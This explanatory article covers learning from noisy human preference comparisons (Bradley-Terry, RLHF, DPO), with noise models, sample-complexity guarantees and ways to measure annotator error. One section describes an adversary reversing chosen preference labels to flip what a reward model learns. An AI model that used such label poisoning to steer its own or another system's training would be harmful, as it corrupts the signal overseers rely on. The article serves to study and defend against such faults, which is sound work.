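# Learning from human preference feedback when some of it is uninformative or wrong

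## Preference comparisons and the guarantees made about learning from them

Learning from human preference feedback means training an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. The outputs may be two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt, or two short clips of a simulated robot. Developers use this method when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each piece of behaviour a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how reward functions go wrong. If the reward only tends to accompany success, the algorithm may find behaviour that collects the reward without achieving the goal. The survey traces the alternative, inferring the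 goal from human judgements, to two independent papers from 2011, though the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later. Most of the theory assumes that people's answers follow a known probability model. In practice, some answers carry no information or favour the worse output, which makes it less clear what a system can learn from them and with how much certainty.

### From a judgement to a label

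In a comparison, a person judges which of two outputs is better, and the recorded answer is called the label. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. If they preferred one clip, the label went to that clip, and if they judged the two equal, the label was split evenly between them. Pairs they could not compare were left out of the database.

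Asking people to compare items can produce faster and more accurate answers than asking for scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning them to either give numbers or pick the larger of two items. They then ordered the numbers to convert them into comparisons. For ages guessed from photographs, direct comparisons were wrong 13% of the time and converted scores 17%, and the median person took 31 seconds to do the task by comparing and 70 by scoring. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

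Scores also depend on who gives them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. In a separate protocol, annotators compared pairs and agreed somewhat better with the group's ranking, though the two protocols' ranges of agreement overlapped.

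A comparison holds at most one bit and leaves out how strong the preference was. Shah and colleagues concluded that comparing beats scoring only where its error rate is low enough to make up for the lost information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) recommends asking for strength directly. Its five labelers gave willingness-to-pay amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and training on those amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on comparisons did. Comparisons are still the usual data for tuning language models, and the guarantees discussed here concern them.

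### Latent reward and the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. The standard one is that every output has a latent reward, an unobserved number r that measures how good it is, and that the person's answer depends on the difference between two such numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

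Two equally good outputs each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the better output wins 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The choice of the best output does not depend on that level.

The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model is useful because the rate at which people's choices split between two outputs shows how far apart the outputs' rewards are. Wang, Liu and Jin proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if people always picked the output with the higher reward, however small the difference, the best course of action could be impossible to identify. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the system must choose between B for certain and an even chance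 of A or C. The right choice depends on whether B's reward is closer to A's or to C's, but perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order of the three.

Much of the theory adds that the reward is linear. Each output has a list of d numerical features, φ, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r = w·φ, with unknown weights w. For a language model, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the features from the network with its last layer removed. The model then becomes

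P(A beats B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))).

For each comparison, the learner receives the difference x = φ(A) − φ(B) and a yes or a no. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, with weights 2 and −1. If A is 0.5 more accurate than B and the same length, then x = (0.5, 0), the reward difference is 1, and the answer is "yes" 73% of the time. The learner estimates w by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

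### Two routes from labels to a trained model

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses outputs; for a language model, it is the probability that the model gives to each answer to a prompt. The older route to a good policy goes through a separate reward model:

1. Sample pairs of answers from a reference model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples, and have people compare them.
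2. Fit a reward model r by maximum likelihood, that is, minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer marked as better and y⁻ the other.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that people judged.

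Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective in step 3 has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this makes the reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the method's standard form (DPO):

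L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

Here E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset; x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer marked as better and y⁻ the answer marked as worse; π_θ is the policy being trained, with parameters θ; π_ref is the fixed reference model; β > 0 sets the strength of the KL penalty; and σ is the logistic function, as before. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every comparison starts with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers the loss on that comparison to about 0.626.

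DPO therefore takes two steps, collecting the comparisons and minimising this loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups DPO and its descendants as direct alignment algorithms. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻, although both probabilities can fall. The update gives a comparison more weight the more strongly the current policy conflicts with its label.

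### How to read a guarantee

The quantity at stake is usually the suboptimality gap, the latent reward that the best policy would earn on average minus what the learned policy earns. A guarantee is a theorem that bounds it. Zhu and colleagues proved one for linear rewards, and in its simplest case it runs:

gap ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · K

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, the suboptimality gap of the policy learned from n comparisons is at most the quantity on the right. C is an unspecified constant, d is the number of features, and K measures coverage, which the next part explains.

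For 10,000 comparisons, 100 features and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10, which is multiplied by the other factors to give the bound on the gap. Four times as many comparisons would halve the square root. Making the guarantee more certain by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would raise it by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the rate √(d/n) in the worst case.

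The factor 1/γ grows with the range of rewards the model allows. It is about 5 if no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, but about 150 if rewards may reach 5. When rewards differ that much, nearly every vote goes one way, and a win rate of 99% is hard to tell from one of 99.9%.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons n that suffices for a gap of at most Δ, found by solving the same inequality for n. For DPO with error-free labels, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put it at roughly κd/(Δ²γ²β²), where κ is their measure of coverage (smaller is better) and γ again reflects the range of rewards. Their result holds for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to rescaling, and for data that vary along every feature direction. Some papers use the term differently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use "sample complexity" only for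 the number of interactions between the system and its environment, and count questions to people separately.

Regret is used in a different setting, where the system keeps choosing outputs and receiving comparisons as it learns. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) defines it as the difference in value between the optimal policy and the policy used in each round, summed over T rounds, with the KL penalty included in the value. A learner that stays 0.1 below the optimum for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100. One whose shortfall in round t is 1/√t has a regret of about 62 over the same period, and its average regret per round keeps falling towards zero.

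### Why data collected beforehand must cover the right differences

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains a lemma that bounds the error of the maximum likelihood reward. With probability 1 − δ, the squared errors in its estimated reward differences, summed over the pairs in the data, stay below a limit that does not grow with the number of comparisons, n. The average squared error therefore shrinks as comparisons accumulate. However, the lemma implies nothing about the error on a pair unlike any in the data.

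Coverage is the extent to which the collected comparisons span the differences between outputs that matter for the best policy. If the reward is linear in accuracy and length, and every comparison pairs a more accurate answer with a less accurate one of the same length, the data determine the weight on accuracy but not the weight on length, however many comparisons there are. K is then large or infinite whenever the best policy depends on length. A system that learns while it acts can go on to collect comparisons between answers of different lengths, but a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset has to assume coverage from the start.

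Even moderately incomplete data does harm. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible outputs in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. This happens because an output that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high estimate by chance. Their remedy, called pessimism, considers all the reward functions that fit the data about as well as the best one and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

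DPO needs broader coverage than the reward-model route. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy may give an answer more than a fixed multiple of the probability the reference model gives it. For the reward-model route, it is enough that this holds for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, although the multiple can still be very large.

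For example, suppose the data compare only answers A and B, and the reference model never produces a third answer, C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives 98% of its probability to C and divides the rest in the right ratio reaches the same minimum as one that never produces C. When the policy is instead trained against a reward model with a KL penalty, the penalty for giving any probability to C is infinite.

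### Split votes and errors

Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels favour the output with the lower reward even when every label is faithful. The share is 27% when the rewards differ by 1, and it approaches zero as the difference grows. This relationship lets a learner estimate the size of the difference from how often such labels occur.

Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the error rate instead falls toward zero as the reward difference grows. Under the 10% assumption, a reward difference of 5 produces a win rate of 94.4% instead of 99.3%, and no difference lifts the rate above 95%. Fitting the plain model to these rates would underestimate large differences the most, giving 2.8 where the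 true difference is 5 and 0.89 where it is 1.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also model the two sources of randomness separately. In their model, a person's judgement is first drawn from a Bradley-Terry model and may then be randomly flipped. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, people answered 2,000 by coin flip and another 1,000 labels were reversed. People would still disagree on some of the remaining 7,000, so no individual label would show which group it belongs to. The bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes that all 10,000 labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but only 7,000 of these do.

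## Describe how the feedback fails

A guarantee for learning from faulty comparisons holds only under a particular noise model, an assumption about how the recorded labels differ from the judgements people would have given faithfully. Choosing the noise model therefore comes before choosing an algorithm. The models differ mainly in whether errors depend on chance alone, the pair of outputs, the person answering, or someone's intention. In the formulas below, p = σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the probability that a faithful judgement favours A, and q is the probability that the recorded label favours A.

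### Coin flips and reversals

An uninformative label would be the same coin flip whichever output was better. The typical cause is inattention, as when a tired annotator clicks through pairs without reading them. If a share u of the labels is uninformative and the rest are faithful, then

q = (1 − u)p + u/2.

Christiano and colleagues' 10% assumption has this form, with u = 0.1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the same formula but fits u to the data, and notes that the earlier paper did not explain the choice of 10%.

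Reward models can still learn when much of the feedback is uninformative. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ratings of how much better one answer was than another, and replaced some with random ratings to imitate fatigue and inattention. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Average accuracy was 84.3% with no replacements, 75.7% when half the ratings were random and 72.2% when three quarters were. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the ratings were random.

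A reversed label is the opposite of the faithful judgement, as when an annotator misreads the instruction and marks the worse answer each time. If a share m of the labels is reversed and the rest are faithful, then q = (1 − m)p + m(1 − p).

When both faults occur, a share 1 − u − m of the labels remains faithful. Adding up the three groups gives

q = (1 − u − m)p + u/2 + m(1 − p) = (1 − u − 2m)p + u/2 + m.

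Now let ε = u/2 + m and s = 1 − 2ε = 1 − u − 2m. The formula becomes q = sp + ε, which equals (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Together, the two faults have the same effect as randomly flipping a faithful label with probability ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume this kind of error, with ε below one half and known to the learner, though in practice they tune ε by cross-validation, checking candidate values on held-out data.

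Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = s(p − 1/2).

Random errors therefore multiply every win rate's distance from an even split by the signal factor s. An extra percentage point of uninformative labels lowers s by one point, and an extra point of reversed labels lowers it by two. A reversed label does twice the harm because an uninformative label is a coin flip, which still agrees with the faithful answer half the time.

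In the running example of 10,000 comparisons, 2,000 coin flips and 1,000 reversals mean that u = 0.2 and m = 0.1, so ε = 0.2 and s = 0.6. About 1,000 of the coin flips match the faithful answer by luck. The other 1,000 and the 1,000 reversals make about 2,000 labels that differ from it, or 20%. The effect on win rates is as follows:

| Reward difference | Faithful win rate p | Recorded win rate q | Difference that the plain Bradley-Terry model would infer from q |
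|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

No output can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons. The outputs keep their order, but a learner that ignores the errors again underestimates large differences the most. Reaching the same accuracy also takes more comparisons when s is smaller.

At u + 2m = 1 the signal factor is zero and every pair splits evenly, whatever the rewards. This happens if all labels are coin flips, or if half are reversed and the rest are faithful. Above that point, the labels favour the worse output on average. Someone who knew this could reverse every label, but they couldn't learn it from the labels, because changing the sign of s and of every reward difference leaves every q the same. Learning from labels with random errors is therefore possible only while u + 2m is below 1.

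It is also impossible to tell from the labels how much of ε comes from coin flips and how much from reversals. A dataset with 4,000 coin flips and no reversals has the same ε as one with 2,000 reversals and no coin flips. The total is enough for a learning algorithm, but someone managing annotators needs to know the split, because attention checks address coin flips and clearer instructions address reversals.

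### Errors that depend on the pair

The identity above requires errors to strike all pairs at the same rate. Yet people find some pairs harder than others, above all when the two outputs are almost equally good. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, set out three standard assumptions about how often a comparison favours the better option:

- **Exact:** it always does.
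- **Bounded error:** it does so with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the options are.
- **Smooth:** the probability rises smoothly from one half as the difference grows, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The split votes that the smooth assumption implies near a tie are part of p and count as faithful. A fault arises when people near a tie make more errors than p already allows for. One way to describe this is to divide the reward difference by a number τ greater than 1:

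q = σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

A hurried annotator who notices only large differences might answer this way. With τ = 2, an output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, while one whose reward is higher by 5 still wins 92% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses this model to simulate uncertain annotators, who judge which of two preferences is stronger. The model is Bradley-Terry with every reward divided by τ, so the order of the outputs does not change.

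*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates a harsher version. It ranks pairs by the reward difference that the current reward model predicts, then reverses every label in the group with the smallest differences. More such labels would only reinforce the wrong preferences. This is a severe test, because a person who cannot tell two outputs apart would presumably guess and pick the better one half the time.

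Difficulty can have other sources. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip rate:

q = (1 − ε(A, B))p + ε(A, B)(1 − p).

One paper argues that the chance of an annotation error must depend on what people are annotating. Long answers, for example, take more effort to compare. Its method predicts how likely each pair's label is to be flipped, using the answers' lengths, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the rewards implied by the model being trained.

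Unequal flip rates distort the learned reward even when the better output still wins most recorded comparisons. Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 for pairs of short answers and 0.4 for pairs of long ones, and the true reward difference is 1 in both a short pair and a long pair. The better answer then wins 68% of recorded comparisons in the short pair and 55% in the long pair. A learner that assumes error-free labels would infer reward differences of 0.78 and 0.19, so the difference in the short pair would appear about four times as large when the two are actually equal.

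Correcting this requires some structure in the flip rates. A recorded win rate of 64% could come from a faithful rate of 64% with no errors, or from one of 73% with a flip rate of 0.2. If every pair could have any flip rate, we could not distinguish between these explanations with any amount of data. Xu and colleagues accordingly claim that their method recovers what could be learned from clean data, but only if it estimates the flip rates accurately.

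The error rate may also depend on which answer is right. *CleanRM* (2026) studies likes and clicks on single responses. A good response is recorded as bad with one probability and a bad response as good with another, and both probabilities depend on the response. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the first answer shown in a comparison is wrong only when the second is better. If the display order is random, however, this habit produces ordinary uninformative labels.

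### Errors that depend on the person

Annotators differ in care and skill, so a flip rate may belong to the person. If annotator j has flip rate ε_j, then

q = (1 − ε_j)p + ε_j(1 − p).

A careful expert might have an error rate near 0, someone who clicks at random has a rate of 0.5, and someone who has misread the instruction has a rate near 1.

The running example could arise if ten people each label 1,000 randomly assigned pairs, where two people always flip a coin, one always reverses the correct label, and seven are faithful. If the labels don't record who gave them, the data look as if every label had a flip rate of 0.2. If they do, a learner could in principle drop the two coin-flippers' labels, flip the reverser's labels back, and have 8,000 faithful labels. If the coin-flippers had instead been assigned most of the long answers, the errors would also depend on the pair.

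People may disagree because their preferences differ, not because some of them are making errors. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulate 30 users who place different weights on qualities such as energy efficiency and stability, and add labelling errors separately. A flip rate can't describe the differences in weights, because each user's faithful answers follow a different reward.

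Such variation limits what can be learned even from error-free answers. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example that works for two equally weighted people. A change might make things worse by 3 for the first person and better by 1 for the second, or worse by 1 for the first and better by 3 for the second. The change is harmful on average in the first case and beneficial in the second, but error-free comparisons produce one vote against it and one vote for it in both. A bound on the error rate alone therefore cannot guarantee that a learner finds what is best on average. The smooth model can provide that guarantee because its vote shares also depend on the size of each difference.

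### Deliberate errors and consistent bias

In the models so far, errors are random once the pair and the person are fixed. In the adversarial model, someone inspects all n records and then changes up to ηn of them however they like, where η is the adversarial fraction. A group of annotators who want to promote a product could have this effect, as could an intruder who edits the database.

Errors can do far more harm when an adversary chooses where to place them than when they occur at random. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example differ in length. Reversing 1,000 labels at random would affect about 100 of those pairs. An adversary with η = 0.1 could reverse the labels on all 1,000 of them and cause the learner to get the wrong sign for the effect of length.

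Errors can also share a direction without anyone intending it. People may favour long or confident answers more than they would on reflection. If b(A) is the undeserved credit that output A receives, then

q = σ(r(A) + b(A) − r(B) − b(B)).

This is a Bradley-Terry model for the reward r + b. It can fit the labels perfectly, so more labels would only make the learner more certain of the wrong reward. If the true weights on accuracy and length are 2 and −1, and annotators give undeserved credit of 1.5 per unit of length, the learner will learn weights of 2 and 0.5 and will score the longer of two equally accurate answers higher.

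Afsharrad and colleagues use "systematic shift" for a different kind of error, in which ratings of preference strength move up or down one level with equal probability. These errors largely cancel out. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% when they shifted every rating and 84.3% when they shifted none. The experiment does not test what happens when all annotators' ratings shift in the same direction.

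### The corresponding names in learning theory

Several of these models have other names in learning theory, mostly from research on halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that assigns a yes-or-no label based on the sign of a weighted sum. If rewards are linear, the rule that picks the better of two outputs is a halfspace, because it depends only on the sign of w·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

**Random classification noise** flips each label independently with one fixed probability below one half. This corresponds to the flip rate ε.

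**Massart noise** lets the probability of a flipped label vary from example to example but caps it below one half. It corresponds to pair-dependent flip rates with such a cap, and to bounded-error comparisons. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) gives an equivalent description in which a fixed share of the labels is selected at random and an adversary controls only those. This adversary cannot choose which labels to control, unlike one who can pick any ηn records.

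**Tsybakov noise** allows flip probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, provided that this does not happen too often. The usual condition is that the share of examples with a flip probability above 1/2 − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. Such errors are natural in near ties. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) describes this model as harder than Massart noise.

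Under **Huber contamination**, each record comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − η and from an arbitrary other distribution with probability η. The bad records can contain strange outputs as well as wrong labels, but whoever designs them cannot choose which honest records they replace. The adversarial model above removes that limit. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a related model, called agnostic in research on halfspaces, in which an adversary may flip any small constant fraction of the labels.

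Research on halfspaces defines noise differently, which can mislead a reader who applies its theorems to comparisons. It treats the label that favours the output with the higher reward as correct, so faithful answers that favour the worse output also count as noise. At a reward difference of 1, this raises the noise rate in the running example from 20% to 36%. Close to a tie, the rate approaches 50% even if every label is faithful. Bradley-Terry data therefore violate the Massart condition unless the rewards in every pair differ by at least some fixed amount, but they can satisfy the Tsybakov condition if near ties are rare enough.

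### How experiments imitate these failures

Researchers cannot observe the latent reward behind a real person's answers, so they often test algorithms on simulated annotators with a known reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a widely used set of these for simulated walking and robotic manipulation. Their starting point is a perfect annotator, who always chooses the clip with the higher total reward. They then change one thing at a time:

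- **Random choice:** answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the better clip wins only with probability p.
- **Mistakes:** the annotator picks the worse clip 10% of the time, however large the difference.
- **Skipping:** the annotator discards a pair if the total rewards of both clips fall below a threshold.
- **Equal preference:** if the totals differ by less than a threshold, each clip gets half the label.
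- **Short-sightedness:** rewards count for less the earlier they occur in the clip, by a factor of 0.9 per step. A reward 20 steps before the end has 12% of the weight of one at the end.

Only two of these, mistakes and short-sightedness, are faults in the sense used above. Mistakes are reversed labels with m = 0.1 and s = 0.8, and short-sightedness is a consistent error in favour of clips that end well. Random choice produces faithful Bradley-Terry labels, while skipping and equal preference withhold or soften an answer without reversing it.

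Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms with each annotator. Both did fairly well with perfect labels, skipping and equal preference, and often did poorly with mistakes and random choice. On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, skipping and equal preference gave better results than perfect labels. Results with random choice were often poor even though both algorithms fit the Bradley-Terry model, which was exactly right for that annotator. A correct noise model therefore does not guarantee good results from a limited number of labels.

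Later experiments combine these faults or make them depend on the content of the pair. Kim and colleagues adapted the five B-Pref variants to good-or-bad ratings of single clips and picked a variant at random for each label. This altered 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. If these were independent flips, s would be 0.68 and 0.44, but the short-sighted variant also introduces systematic errors.

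Li and colleagues made labeling errors more likely when two clips were similar, when the forces at the robot's joints differed greatly, or when the predicted rewards were close. With 10% to 40% of labels wrong, they tested RIME, an algorithm that filters out suspect labels and was designed for errors at a uniform rate. RIME did much worse than under uniform errors in some settings, and algorithms without a filter beat it in most. On a two-legged walking task, however, errors tied to joint forces did less damage than uniform errors. Li and colleagues also used language models as annotators and found that the models' errors resembled these content-dependent errors, so uniform errors may represent them poorly too.

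### Which errors more data can remove

The table is for cases where the comparisons cover the differences that matter. "Yes" means that, if the learner suits the noise model, the error in the learned reward differences can shrink towards zero with more comparisons.

| Noise model | What the learner has to know or assume | Can the error vanish with more data? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative labels, share u | One rate for all pairs, with u below 1; its value, or enough data to fit it | Yes |
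| Reversed labels, share m | One rate for all pairs, with m below 1/2; its value, or enough data to fit it | Yes |
| Both together, flip rate ε = u/2 + m | u + 2m below 1; only the total ε matters | Yes |
| More errors near ties, with differences divided by τ | The shape of the curve that links differences to win rates | Yes for the order; the scale also requires τ |
| Flip rate depends on the pair | A ceiling below 1/2 for the order; accurate flip rates for the sizes of differences | Yes for the order of pairs compared often enough; for sizes, only with accurate rates |
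| Flip rate depends on the annotator | Who gave each label, and either the individual rates or enough reliable annotators to estimate them | Yes |
| Adversarial fraction η, or Huber contamination | An upper limit on η | In general no; an error that depends on η remains |
| Errors in a consistent direction | The bias itself, or evidence from outside the comparisons | No |

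## Measure how much of the feedback is wrong

Many corrections for faulty labels need a value for the flip rate ε, and managing annotators also requires knowing how ε splits into guessing (u) and reversals (m). Measuring these takes extra labels. The estimate must be more precise when the data are noisier. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points when the rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%.

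Four kinds of check are available:

- Mix in pairs whose better output is already known, and count the wrong labels.
- Give the same pair to two people, and count how often they agree.
- Give the same pair to one person twice, some time apart, and count how often the answers match.
- Let people skip a pair or declare a tie, and count how often they do.

### The running example on clear pairs

Call a pair clear if a faithful annotator practically always picks the better output, so that p = 1. In the running example, the error rate on clear pairs with known answers is then ε itself, 20%, which leaves the split between guessing and reversals open. Two independent annotators agree on a clear pair if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

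(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

The error rate can also be calculated from the agreement rate. An agreement rate a on clear pairs implies a signal factor of s = √(2a − 1), here √0.36 = 0.6, and so ε = 0.2. Researchers often report agreement corrected for chance, for example as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the display order is random, kappa is 2a − 1 = 0.36, or s². A kappa of 0.36 therefore describes the same labels as an error rate of 20%, though it may sound worse.

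Repeats provide the split. Suppose that people who reverse a pair do so both times, while people who flip a coin flip a new one. Faithful and reversed answers then always match, and coin flips match half the time, so self-agreement is

1 − u/2 = 90%.

This gives u = 0.2, so m = ε − u/2 = 0.1. With 400 known-answer labels and 400 repeats, all independent, the 95% margins of error are about ±4 percentage points for ε, ±6 for u and ±5 for m.

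### What breaks when an assumption fails

Test pairs with known answers measure the error rate only if people treat them like any other pairs. If the coin-flippers recognise the tests and answer them carefully, only the reversals remain and the measured rate is 10%. The answer key must also be right. If the experts who wrote it are independently wrong on 5% of pairs, the measured rate rises to 23%. Pairs that are less clear than they seem have a similar effect. Even a perfect measurement on clear pairs may understate the error rate on long or difficult ones.

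We can estimate the error rate ε from how often two people agree only if their errors are independent. If the same misleading answers fooled everyone on the same 20% of pairs, annotators would always agree and still be wrong 20% of the time. The formula also gives the same 68% agreement for error rates of 20% and 80%, so we have to assume that people are right more often than wrong to tell which it is.

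The repeat test depends most on its assumptions. The 90% figure assumes that an annotator who guesses at random on a pair does so both times it is shown, as when two annotators in ten never read the pairs. If every annotator instead guesses on a random fifth of showings, they attend to both showings of a pair only 64% of the time, and self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 82%. Setting 1 − u/2 equal to 82% would give u = 0.36 and m = 0.02, although the true values are still 0.2 and 0.1.

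If the reversals are random slips rather than a stable misreading, self-agreement falls to 72.5%, and the same formulas give u = 0.55 and m = −0.075. A share can't be negative, so an assumption must be wrong. If coin-flippers remember and repeat their first answers, self-agreement rises to 100% and all the errors look like reversals.

Asking people to confirm an earlier answer can't replace asking the question again without showing them that answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor measure of label errors. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed standard accuracy on pairs. In the simple model of random flips, the halving point falls inside that range, since s = 0.5 when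 ε = 0.25.

### Why agreement alone cannot settle the matter

On pairs that are not clear, two people can disagree without either making an error. If both draw their judgements from the same Bradley-Terry model, they agree with probability

1/2 + 2s²(p − 1/2)².

At a reward difference of 1, the agreement rate is 61% with no errors and 54% with the running example's errors. An agreement rate of 68% could therefore come from clear pairs with many errors or from closer pairs with none. Differences in values can also produce it. The table gives four explanations for why 80% of the labels on a pair might favour A.

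| What produces the labels | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Share with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 80%, afresh each time | 68% | 68% | 0% |
| 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% have no preference and guess | 68% | 80% | 40% |
| Running example: 70% faithful, 10% reverse, 20% guess | 68% | 90% | 20% |

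*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which explanations each kind of label can distinguish. It describes a pair of outputs, A and B, by three numbers. The average preference μ, which is 0.6 throughout the table, is the share of labels for A minus the share for B. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance between people in how far each leans towards A, on a scale from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). The third number, α, is the share of judgements without a strict preference, where the person sees a tie, refuses or finds the outputs impossible to compare. In the model, that person picks A or B with equal probability if the interface forces a choice.

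Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. The labels are compatible with any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For μ = 0.6, α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.64 − α. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not narrow these ranges. If two explanations have the same μ, any test that uses such labels to tell them apart is wrong with probability at least one half under one of them.

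Repeats make τ measurable, because

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ/2.

In the running example this is 32% − 10% = 22%, so τ = 0.44. If people can abstain, the share who do gives α. Measuring both τ and α requires repeats as well as an option to abstain, because neither alone determines both values.

The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their stable leaning is fixed, which would be false if they remembered their first answer. It also can't be used to tell why people disagree. In the running example, the τ of 0.44 comes entirely from differences between people who answer faithfully, people who reverse their answers and people who guess, not from differences in values. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn that persistent disagreement may reflect different readings of the task. A person who clicks without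 reading may never press "skip", and α would then miss the guessing. A close call and a clear pair with random slips both match the table's first row, so distinguishing them requires a known answer in addition to repeats and abstentions.

### How many answers the tests need

Saravanan and colleagues use τ and α to decide what to do about each pair: average the disagreement away, personalise, or ask for more information. Their theorem guarantees the right decision on all of |Q| pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each pair receives at least

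- (128/Γ²) · log(6|Q|/δ) ordinary labels,
- (32/Γ²) · log(6|Q|/δ) repeats by the same person, and
- (2/Γ²) · log(6|Q|/δ) labels with an option to abstain.

Γ is the smallest distance between τ or α and the threshold at which the decision changes. For one pair, with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes that the theorem shows to be sufficient are about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeats and 960 labels with an option to abstain, which is more than anyone collects for a single pair. Fewer may be enough. In simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind reliably separated the three cases, but the simulated labels came from the paper's own model, not from real annotators.

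Estimating an average over a dataset takes far fewer labels than making a decision about each pair. Sending 400 clear pairs to two people each, and another 400 twice to one person, is enough to measure the 22-point gap in the running example to within about 5 points. This shows how much persistent disagreement there is overall, but not which pairs it affects.

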